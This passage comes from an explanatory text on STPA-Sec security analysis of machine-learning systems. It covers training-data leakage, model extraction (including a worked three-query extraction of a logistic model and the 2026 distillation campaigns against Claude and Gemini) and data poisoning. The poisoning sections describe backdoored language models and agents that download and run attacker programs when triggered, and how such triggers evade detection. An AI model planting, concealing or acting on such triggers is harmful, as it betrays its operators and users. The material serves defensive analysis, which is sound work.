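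| Hospital files | A loss if the selection of patients reveals a condition | A loss to the patient | Usually what the model is for, but may harm people with the trait |
| Military sensor recordings | Usually a measurement | A loss if the recording is secret | Often a loss |

Anyone can read a public blog post, so its author seldom has reason to hide that a developer trained a model on it, and may even want to prove it. A novelist suing a developer would welcome a reliable membership test, while the developer might count disclosure of its training sources as a loss. Extraction could harm the novelist if people read the copied text instead of buying the book, although Cooper cautions that extraction alone does not establish such harm.

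For a hospital, how much membership reveals depends on how the data team chose the records. If a town's only general hospital trains a model on every admission over twenty years, most residents may be members, and membership reveals little. But membership reveals that a patient was treated for an opioid overdose if the hospital trained the model only on such patients. An outsider has to know the selection rule to infer this, but hospitals often publish such details, so a worst-case analysis should assume that the outsider has read them.

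For the military dataset, traits of the whole collection matter more than whether it contains a particular image, which reverses the usual priorities. An adversary is unlikely to have a copy of a particular drone image or to care whether it was in the training data. They would rather know whether the images include their newest vehicle, or a valley they thought nobody was watching. Carlini and colleagues mention a comparable case: a classifier trained on Bitcoin logs can reveal whether the machines' owners had patched them against two known flaws.

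A side result from Banaei and colleagues suggests how such an attack might work. After they added thousands of scientific papers to the training data, the model also became better at predicting unseen papers from the same source. This improvement was larger than the additional effect of having seen a particular paper. It complicates tests of individual membership, but an adversary could use a similar effect to find out what kinds of data a model had trained on.

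Differential privacy for single images would not be enough to prevent this, because it is designed to preserve patterns that many records share. The base would have to restrict access to the model or choose its training data with this risk in mind. The membership of some individual images may also matter a great deal. For example, if only one informant could have taken a photograph, evidence that the military has it could get the informant killed.

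### Naming the people in the data

An analysis of leakage does not need a physical loss like the informant's death, because neither a hazard nor a loss has to be physical. For example, the clinic's model can give accurate answers to everyone who asks while outsiders use those answers to identify a patient.

Kawamoto and colleagues also treat leakage of sensitive training data as a type of damage separate from malfunction. But their classification starts from assets, so it identifies which dataset leaked and not who is worse off. In STPA-Sec, a leak counts as a loss only if a listed stakeholder would object to it.

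Analysts can easily overlook the people affected by a training-data leak. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* describes an image-sharing site that trains a model to detect violent pictures. It suggests requiring that users cannot extract those pictures from the model, since some may contain private information about a user whom others had harassed. If that person has since closed their account, they would no longer count as a user, a customer or an operator.

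The analyst can include this person without knowing their name by adding "people described in the training data" as a stakeholder. For the addiction clinic, this group covers current and former patients. It does not cover people whom an attacker wrongly identifies as patients, or people with the blood marker who never visited the clinic, so both need separate entries.

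## Model theft and model extraction

Attacks on a trained model can expose the people in its training data, and they can also harm the organization that trained it. The organization's loss depends on whether an outsider steals the weights file, calculates the weights from the model's answers, trains another model to imitate those answers, or learns a secret detail of the design.

### What the owner loses

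Weight theft is the worst case because the thief can run the model without paying, study it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The owner loses secrecy, exclusive use, and control over who uses the model and with what safeguards. Closing the thief's account doesn't help, because the thief no longer needs an account to use the model.

Exact extraction has almost the same result as model theft but doesn't require a break-in. An outsider queries the model and calculates its weights from the answers. This method is practical only for small models.

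For large models, outsiders settle for an approximate copy. They collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. The owner's weights stay secret, and the student usually performs worse than the teacher. But the owner is no longer the only supplier of the capabilities the student learned, and the student's developer decides which safeguards the student has.

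An outsider may also want only one detail of a model. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) separates attacks that recover a model's weights from attacks that recover its architecture (how its parts fit together) or its hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training). In 2024, for example, Carlini and colleagues used public interfaces to recover the final layer of some commercial language models, which also revealed the models' internal width. After such an attack, the owner still has exclusive use of the model, but a rival may be able to skip some expensive experiments.

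Most of the public evidence concerns approximate copying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that spies used to break into companies to get such trade secrets, whereas anyone with ordinary access to a model can now try to clone some of its abilities. Google did not see any of the government-backed hacking groups it tracks directly attack frontier models (the most capable ones) during 2025. This is only weak evidence that nobody stole any weights, since a careful thief would leave few traces.

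### Calculating a small model

A logistic model is simple enough to extract by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the total z and the confidence p are:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Anyone who sees p can reverse the second formula to get z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each returned confidence therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A model with d inputs has d weights and one offset, so, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out, d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

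Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the offset is 0.5. Three queries reveal them:

| Query | Confidence returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

Rounding the confidences to two decimal places barely protects the model. The attacker would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an offset of about 0.49, which are close enough for most purposes.

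Returning only "yes" or "no" protects the model more. The three queries would then return yes, yes and no, as they would from many other models. Even unlimited queries could not reveal the scale of the weights, since a model with weights of 4 and −2 and an offset of 1 gives the same answer as the original for every input. But an attacker who wants only the decisions doesn't need the scale. Tramèr and colleagues copied several types of model from labels alone, with more than 99 percent agreement, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

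They also tested their attacks on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They extracted a logistic model from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree from BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the larger attack would have cost between about $0.40 and $20.

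### Imitating a large model

This calculation doesn't scale to a large language model. A model with a billion weights has a billion unknowns, so the attacker would need at least a billion numbers from the service. The equations would also be much harder to solve. In a logistic model, taking the logarithm undoes the only curved step, but a large network has many layers of curved steps, each acting on the results of the previous one. Tramèr and colleagues extended their method to neural networks, but these were tiny by today's standards.

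Chat services also return text rather than a full set of probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher model's probabilities. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that, so the copier has to train on the text the teacher generates.

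The student therefore learns how the teacher responds to the kinds of prompt that the copier sent, and it may respond quite differently from the teacher to other kinds. Copying can fail even on familiar prompts. According to Interconnects, researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

### The campaigns of 2026

Distillation is an ordinary technique when the teacher model's owner permits it. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and LawAI quotes White House science official Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is over companies that collect answers in bulk from a competitor that forbids it.

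In February 2026, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

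The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
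| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of intensity. DeepSeek's total is 8 percent of Alibaba's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

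The US government supported the accusations. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

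### What the copiers gained

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy group SCSP, cautions that the exchange counts are the providers' own allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Even accurate counts would measure how much the service released rather than how much its owner lost.

In February, Lambert tried to estimate in Interconnects how useful the data might have been. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. One fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. He concluded that those two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

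The September figures make the second judgment out of date. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's later exchanges would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens and Alibaba's 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Not all of these tokens would have become training data, since Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure.

The three agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of its models. But Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the timing, Fable 5 likely had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher. Both claims could be partly right, since Moonshot might have collected the data but gained little from it.

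Lambert also expects distillation to matter less over time, because it is most useful for getting a model started in an unfamiliar subject. After that, much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student model learns from its own attempts, so the copier still has to do a great deal of work and pay for the computing.

The disagreement over these gains matters a great deal to an owner who has listed lost revenue as a loss, but less to one who has listed loss of exclusive control.

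### Copying as a loss in itself

When a company sells access to its model, an analyst can trace the loss of exclusive control over it directly to the query interface, where the service may keep giving access to a customer who has already received too many outputs.

Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A limit on each account would have achieved little, because the service's process model represented one copier as thousands of small customers. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them together. It also summarizes Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the answers less useful for training.

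Some defenses can cause losses of their own. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. In STPA, an altered response is a control action, so analysts would ask when it is unsafe, such as when the service has mistaken an honest customer for a distiller. A software company that buys access through a reseller might look like a distiller, receive a slightly worse answer and unknowingly build a product on it. A visible refusal would be safer for that customer, although it would alert a real distiller.

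Protecting one model can lead attackers to copy another instead. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's model. A company with several models should therefore include all of them in the system boundary, or its analysts may count a shift from one model to another as a successful defense.

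Model extraction harms the company whose model is copied, and it may also expose the data of people who use the copier's service. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that extraction doesn't typically put average users at risk, because it leaves the targeted service's confidentiality, availability and integrity intact. According to Anthropic, however, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some requests contained internal code and working passwords. These customers thought they were using Kimi, so they had no reason to expect another company to receive their data.

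People who use neither service could also be harmed if the copy has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student model trained on its exchanges. It also found that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student's developer can add safeguards, but Anthropic cannot require them. An analyst would therefore link the copying to death or injury as well as to lost business.

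### Copying as a step toward physical harm

For other owners, the copy matters only because of what an attacker can do with it. Suppose the logistic model from the earlier example controls a perimeter alarm. Its first input measures movement, its second measures background noise, and the alarm sounds when the confidence is above 0.5. An intruder whose movement measures 1 on a quiet night produces a confidence of 0.924 and sets off the alarm.

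After copying the weights with three queries, the intruder can calculate that z = 2 − noise + 0.5 without querying the model again. If the noise exceeds 2.5, z falls below zero and the confidence falls below 0.5. A loud enough generator near the fence would therefore hide the same movement.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) warns that an attack developed on a copy of the model may leave no noticeable traffic, because the attacker can test it offline. The paper recommends a minimum time between queries to slow down attackers who test each attempt on the real service. This limit does not affect tests on a copy, which can run as fast as the attacker's own computer allows.

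Some research has examined this kind of attack where physical safety is the main concern. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) built prototype attacks on machine-learning models for nuclear reactors that would run remotely or autonomously. In one scenario, an insider used a model's answers to work out how it behaves, and they tried to reproduce neural networks with automated model-building tools. On a typical signal, one copy's prediction differed glaringly from the original's.

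A poor copy may still be dangerous, because an intruder needs it to be accurate only for the inputs they plan to use, whereas a rival needs it to work on most of what customers ask. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish between the average error on realistic inputs and the average error on inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. The base could not tell from either average whether a copy was accurate for a quiet intruder beside a loud generator.

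The attack could also fail, because an input that fools the copy will not always fool the original, and an intruder may get only one attempt. STPA-Sec's worst-case approach requires analysts to include the scenario anyway.

The two uses of a copy lead to different entries in an analysis. These illustrations follow a company that sells access to a model and a military base that uses one in its surveillance drones:

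| | Company selling access | Military base |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Exclusive control over proprietary technology | Death or injury, failed mission |
| System-level vulnerability | The service has released enough for a rival to reproduce it | An intruder is inside the perimeter and the system raises no alarm |
| Insecure control action | The service leaves access open to an organization that has reached its limit | The drone does not report an intruder in view |
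| Loss scenario | The organization hides behind thousands of accounts | The intruder has used a copy of the vision model to design a disguise |
| A constraint that would help | Count what each organization receives, not each account | Require a second type of sensor to watch the same area |

The base's second sensor would not protect the company's product. The company's query limit might help the base a little, but not if the attacker captures a drone and takes the weights from it.

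Copying a model can also lead to a loss of privacy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some models, such as kernel logistic regression, store training records, so a successful copy reveals them. Other attacks on training data work better when the attacker can examine the weights. A clinic with no commercial interest in its model may therefore still have to prevent copying to protect its patients' privacy.

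### Keeping the weights in a data center

Query limits don't protect the weights file from someone who can reach the computers that store it. The data-center exercise by Comer (RAND) and Young considered a nation-state attacker of this kind.

They began with goals and losses, then wrote out the steps of the data center's work and a generic architecture. Next they removed every step and feature that the work didn't require. They defined the behavior and constraints that the remaining controllers needed, then repeated the process in more detail. This led to five decisions. The published material does not state the reasons for these decisions, but the last column of the table gives a possible reason for each.

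| Topic | Decision | How it could protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System availability | Tolerate delays and run intermittently | Staff can shut the center down when something looks wrong |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking | Nobody can copy the file over a network or send a malicious update |
| Design approach | Custom and special-purpose | There are fewer unnecessary features to exploit |
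| Material flow | Restrict physical inputs | Tampered equipment is harder to bring in |
| Human presence | Keep very few people on site | Fewer people could carry a copy out |

The public account of the exercise is six slides, with no list of losses, control diagram or insecure control actions. An outside reader therefore can't check whether the five decisions follow from the losses or whether those losses included weight theft. Comer and Young note that they departed considerably from the usual STPA process, which required a facilitator, and that accurate refinement was possible only with subject-matter experts. Another team might struggle to repeat the work from the slides.

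The decisions would protect much less against distillation. A data center that tolerates delay and has no network connection could train a model or work through a batch of problems, but it could not run a chat service. To sell access, the company would have to copy the weights to connected computers or find another way to deliver answers. In either case, customers could train their own models on those answers. The design therefore protects a model best before the company starts selling access to it.

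### How quickly the loss shrinks

The value of a stolen model falls as free alternatives improve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

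Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?* reports 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't prepare for private questions, which may explain the difference.

By these estimates, someone who steals the best public model on its release day gains roughly three to ten months over someone who waits for a free equivalent. An owner who cares only about staying ahead could set a time limit on the secrecy requirement and spend less on protecting older models. Distillation should give a shorter lead, because the copier has to collect the model's answers and train a student model on them. Alibaba's campaign, for example, targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rather than the more capable Fable. But copiers can start again with each release. In the February case, MiniMax redirected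 nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

Copying may be one reason the gap is short, so the short gap is not good evidence that copying does little harm. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, is one of the companies Anthropic accuses of copying. If developers stopped protecting their models because free ones were close behind, the gap might shrink further.

The gap is also weak evidence about models that a company has not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who stole one could gain a longer lead and dangerous abilities that defenders have not had time to prepare for. Once a free model has the same abilities, the stolen copy adds little danger.

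None of this applies to the base's vision model. A better free model would not show an intruder which disguise the drones will miss, so a copy of the base's model stays useful for as long as the base uses that model. Even after retraining, a disguise designed for the old model could still work on the new one.

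## Corrupted learned behavior and mission failure

A disguise that hides an intruder from the base's drones exploits a flaw the vision model already has, but an attacker who can alter the training data can plant a flaw of their choosing, such as a tendency to overlook anyone wearing a certain badge. The planted flaw causes harm by stopping the model from doing what the base relies on it to do, even if the attacker never copies the model or learns anything secret from it.

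### Integrity of a file and integrity of behavior

Security engineers usually define integrity as a property of data. NIST's *data integrity* entry defines it as nobody having altered the data in an unauthorized manner in storage, during processing or in transit. An industrial security standard, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, adds that the term refers to whether data values stay constant, not whether their source is trustworthy.

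This kind of integrity is easy to check for a weights file. The developer calculates a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and the operator recalculates it before loading the model. If even one bit has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

Learned behavior has integrity if the model still does what its owner accepted it to do. A model can have either kind of integrity without the other:

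| | Behavior as accepted | Behavior corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **File unchanged** | Normal operation | The developer trained the model on poisoned data before calculating the checksum |
| **File changed** | The developer retrained the model on new images, and it still reports the same intruders | An intruder edited the weights |

When training data is poisoned, the checksum still matches because the model was corrupted before the checksum was computed. The model's behavior also hasn't changed since the base accepted it, so "unchanged since acceptance" would be a poor definition of behavioral integrity. The base accepted the model on the understanding that it would report intruders, and the model has never fully done so.

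Retraining, by contrast, can change nearly every weight, so the old checksum no longer matches even if the drones behave just as well. An authorized update does not violate NIST's definition, but a new checksum can't show whether the update was harmless. The developer has to test the behavior again, even if the new data are clean. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself sets off a model's hidden behavior.

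The checksum is still useful because it shows that the drones are running the model the base tested. Without it, the test results might apply to a different file.

### What to compare the model with

Developers train a vision model on examples largely because they can't write complete rules for recognizing a person, so they have no full specification to check its behavior against. They could instead check it against its validation results, a list of stated requirements or a reference model.

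**Validation results** are the model's scores on a fixed set of tests. They are easy to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles rare inputs. If the badge appears in one image in a million, a random test set of 10,000 images has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden triggers in language models and compared them with clean ones. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

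Stated requirements can cover inputs that nobody has tested. "The system reports every person inside the perimeter" includes people with the badge, so the base has grounds for calling the model corrupted if it fails to report them. But vision models miss some people, so the requirement has to tolerate some errors, and a planted flaw may fit within that tolerance. Owners can also forget to state a requirement. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built some models that write negatively about one famous person. An owner who required only accurate answers and refusals of harmful requests might have no rule against this.

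**A reference model** is a trusted model whose answers the developer compares with the suspect model's. The comparison can reveal differences even on inputs whose right answer nobody knows. However, Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors usually have no model they know to be clean. A reference model trained on the same web pages might have the same trigger, and then the two models would agree. Harmless retraining also produces differences, so someone has to work out which ones matter.

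The requirements best define what the model should do, because validation results and reference models can also contain the corruption. Those two serve better as evidence that the model meets the requirements. An owner could record all three at acceptance, along with the training data's source and the errors the stakeholders agreed to tolerate.

### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

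Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount.

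To measure the effect, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any size.

The table shows how much easier this makes an attack on a large model. The last column is calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

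| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

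The number 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. In a related experiment that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

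### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu and colleagues tested that missing step a year later. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, a successfully poisoned agent would try to download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

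One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request might include. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the attack succeeded after all the clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
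| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8 percent per attempt could produce the 92.7 percent figure. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command.

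Smaller doses were much less effective. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1 to 0.0005 percent cut the success rate from 20 to 1.4 percent. The smaller dose was still 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why a similar amount of poison rarely produced a harmful action in this one. Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of training data constant, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays fixed as the data grow.

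An attacker on the open web also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that text left in public comments would get there. The simulation used stored web pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. At these rates, planted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13 percent of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data.

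Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor. The bias persisted after clean instruction training, but larger models kept less of it, with retention falling from about 40 percent at 65 million parameters to under 15 percent at 709 million. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that triggers worked better in larger models. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a specific trigger, because the clean data never contradict the triggered response. Neither study tested this explanation, and both used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so an analyst should not assume that size protects a model.

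### Looking for a hidden trigger

If poisoned data can get through the filters, the model's owner would want to find the trigger in the finished model. Hughes and colleagues tested methods for finding triggers on about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion parameters. The searcher had the weights and knew what kind of bad behavior to look for, but did not have the training data or a clean reference model.

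Three methods that optimize a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, but they found other strings that got past the model's safeguards. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings worked whenever the trigger was effective, but the researchers had included the correct trigger among the candidates. A real searcher would not know whether the list included it, and a list of single tokens would miss a trigger such as a writing style.

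Other methods have similar gaps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a poisoned model will reveal its trigger if it generates enough text without a prompt. The trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts related to it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases, using two small models. But an attacker who knew about this test could train the model so that the trigger no longer ranked first.

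If a search finds a trigger, the owner has a good reason to reject the model, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model has no trigger, especially if the attacker knew which search the owner would use.

### Bringing training into the control diagram

Since testing the finished model may not reveal poisoning, analysts also need to examine how the data got into it. Published STPA work seldom does this. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and its table lists only two that modeled development as well as operation.

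Their own extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying a model. They applied it to an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation. Analysts using ordinary STPA could find that the learned controller fails to send the correct braking signal. With the added loops, analysts could also trace this failure to a developer who had left a goal out of the reward function, the rule that scores the controller's actions during training.

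The braking study concerns human error, but the same diagram can also show poisoning. The data team's command "add this source to the training data" is insecure when an outsider can edit the source and nobody checks what they have added. For the drones, the source could be a contractor's collection of labeled images. The analysts can then ask what feedback the data team receives, such as who supplied each image and when it last changed.

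Qi and colleagues rate their method, DeepSTPA, as more comprehensive than STPA but slower and harder to use, based on their own judgment rather than a measured comparison. DeepSTPA also examines the model's individual layers. This probably helps less with poisoning, because designers can restrict a data source without knowing which layer would store the trigger.

### A vulnerability or a loss?

Suppose the drones' vision model has been overlooking the badge for a year, but nobody wearing one has come near the fence. If corrupted behavior is a loss, the base suffered it when the model went into service, but if it is a vulnerability, the base has been in danger without yet losing anything.

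Corrupted behavior usually fits better as a vulnerability than as a loss. The stakeholders object to it because an intruder could kill someone or stop the base from working, and both outcomes are already listed as losses. In the worst-case environment, an intruder wears the badge, and the designers clearly want to prevent the drones from overlooking that person.

Analysts could write the vulnerability as "the drones do not report a kind of intruder they are supposed to report". This wording also covers a model that misses people in snow because its training images were all taken in summer.

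The rival view is that a dormant trigger has already done damage, because the base no longer has good reason to trust its drones. The guards may feel as confident as before, but they are relying on tests that missed the flaw. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger makes this argument more persuasive, since an ordinary request can set it off without further action by the attacker, so a trigger may be dormant only by luck.

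If somebody discovers the trigger, a responsible commander would ground the drones, and the base would lose its surveillance even if no intruder had ever worn the badge. A convincing false rumor of poisoning could have the same effect. In both cases, the loss is the mission, and the vulnerable state is that the base cannot tell whether its drones are fit to use. Analysts can include that state without listing trust as a separate loss. Doing so would lead them to constraints such as keeping an older, independently trained model ready as a replacement.

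Some stakeholders value justified trust for its own sake. A laboratory that certifies models mainly sells that trust, so certifying a poisoned model damages its product even if the trigger never fires. The laboratory could reasonably list "loss of justified confidence in certified models" as a loss. An ordinary user of the model probably does not need to list it.

As with a copied model, the choice affects which defenses count. If planting the trigger is the loss, only measures that keep poison out of the model can prevent it. If the corrupted behavior is a vulnerability, designers can also limit what happens when the trigger fires. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few privileges, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Nobody needs to know the trigger to use these measures, because the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do harm.

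This defense works less well when the harmful behavior is an omission. A drone that overlooks an intruder reports nothing, just as it would if no intruder were there, so there is no suspicious command to block. The base's second type of sensor would help, as it does against disguises.

### What counts as mission failure

Many lists of losses include "failed mission," but analysts need to know what the mission requires before they can trace corrupted behavior to it. Young and Leveson describe mission assurance as the ability to complete a mission while enforcing constraints on how the system does it. A nuclear power plant, for example, has to produce power without releasing radioactivity. It fails to provide its function if it shuts down, even safely, and it violates a constraint if it leaks radioactivity while running.

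A usable definition also needs a limit on how much worse the service can get before the mission has failed. The entries for the drones could be:

| Part of the definition | Illustrative entry for the base |
|---|---|
| Function | Tell the guards about people inside the perimeter in time for them to respond |
| Constraints | Do not injure anyone, leave the permitted airspace or reveal where the guards are |
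| Limit on degradation | Report at least 95% of intruders within two minutes, and do not consistently miss any kind of intruder |

The last clause addresses attacks like the badge. Suppose the drones normally report 97 percent of intruders, and one intruder in 1,000 wears the badge. If the drones miss every intruder wearing it, the overall rate falls only to about 96.9 percent. The system still meets the 95 percent limit, although an attacker who knows about the badge can get in every time. A limit on the average rate is reasonable for accidental errors, but not for errors an attacker can choose to exploit.

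Stakeholders have to supply these entries. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) describes doing this for a small reconnaissance drone in a structured discussion called a War Room. An analyst asked two commanders and two system designers what the mission was for, what would make it fail, and what they would do if parts of the drone stopped working.

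They distinguished mission failure from degradation. Without video, the mission would fail, and the commanders might have to send soldiers to look instead. Losing satellite navigation would compromise the mission, but it might still succeed because the drone could continue on its inertial navigation system. A security team would not learn this difference by ranking parts by how easily someone could attack them.

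The commanders' criteria also allow the same mission to count as both a success and a failure. Success meant collecting and transmitting clear, continuous video of the area, whatever it showed. Failure meant not detecting a real threat there. A drone could meet both criteria by sending perfect video of a threat that nobody notices. This matters more when a model analyzes the video, because the model can fail to detect an intruder even when every camera and radio link works. The base should therefore define success by what the guards learn in time rather than by video quality.

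Carter and colleagues concluded that the integrity of the video feed should have top priority, but they did not cover how to protect it. Their example was a hypothetical mission with no attacks or tests, so it shows what stakeholders can contribute but not whether the resulting design would be more secure.

The same research group extended the approach in *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017). They connect each mission requirement to the functions that support it, and each function to the components that carry it out. They then search public databases for known attacks on those components and trace the connections upward to find which requirements an attack would affect. Components with no connection to the mission may need less attention, although in the worst case every component is connected.

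For a trained model, the connections would be more useful than the databases. A public database may list a flaw in the software that runs the vision model, but it can't list a trigger that nobody has discovered in this particular copy. Analysts could add "the model has learned to ignore some intruders" by hand and trace it upward through the same connections. They would also need to include the training data as a component so that they could link it to the attacks that corrupt it.

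### What the drone exercise adds

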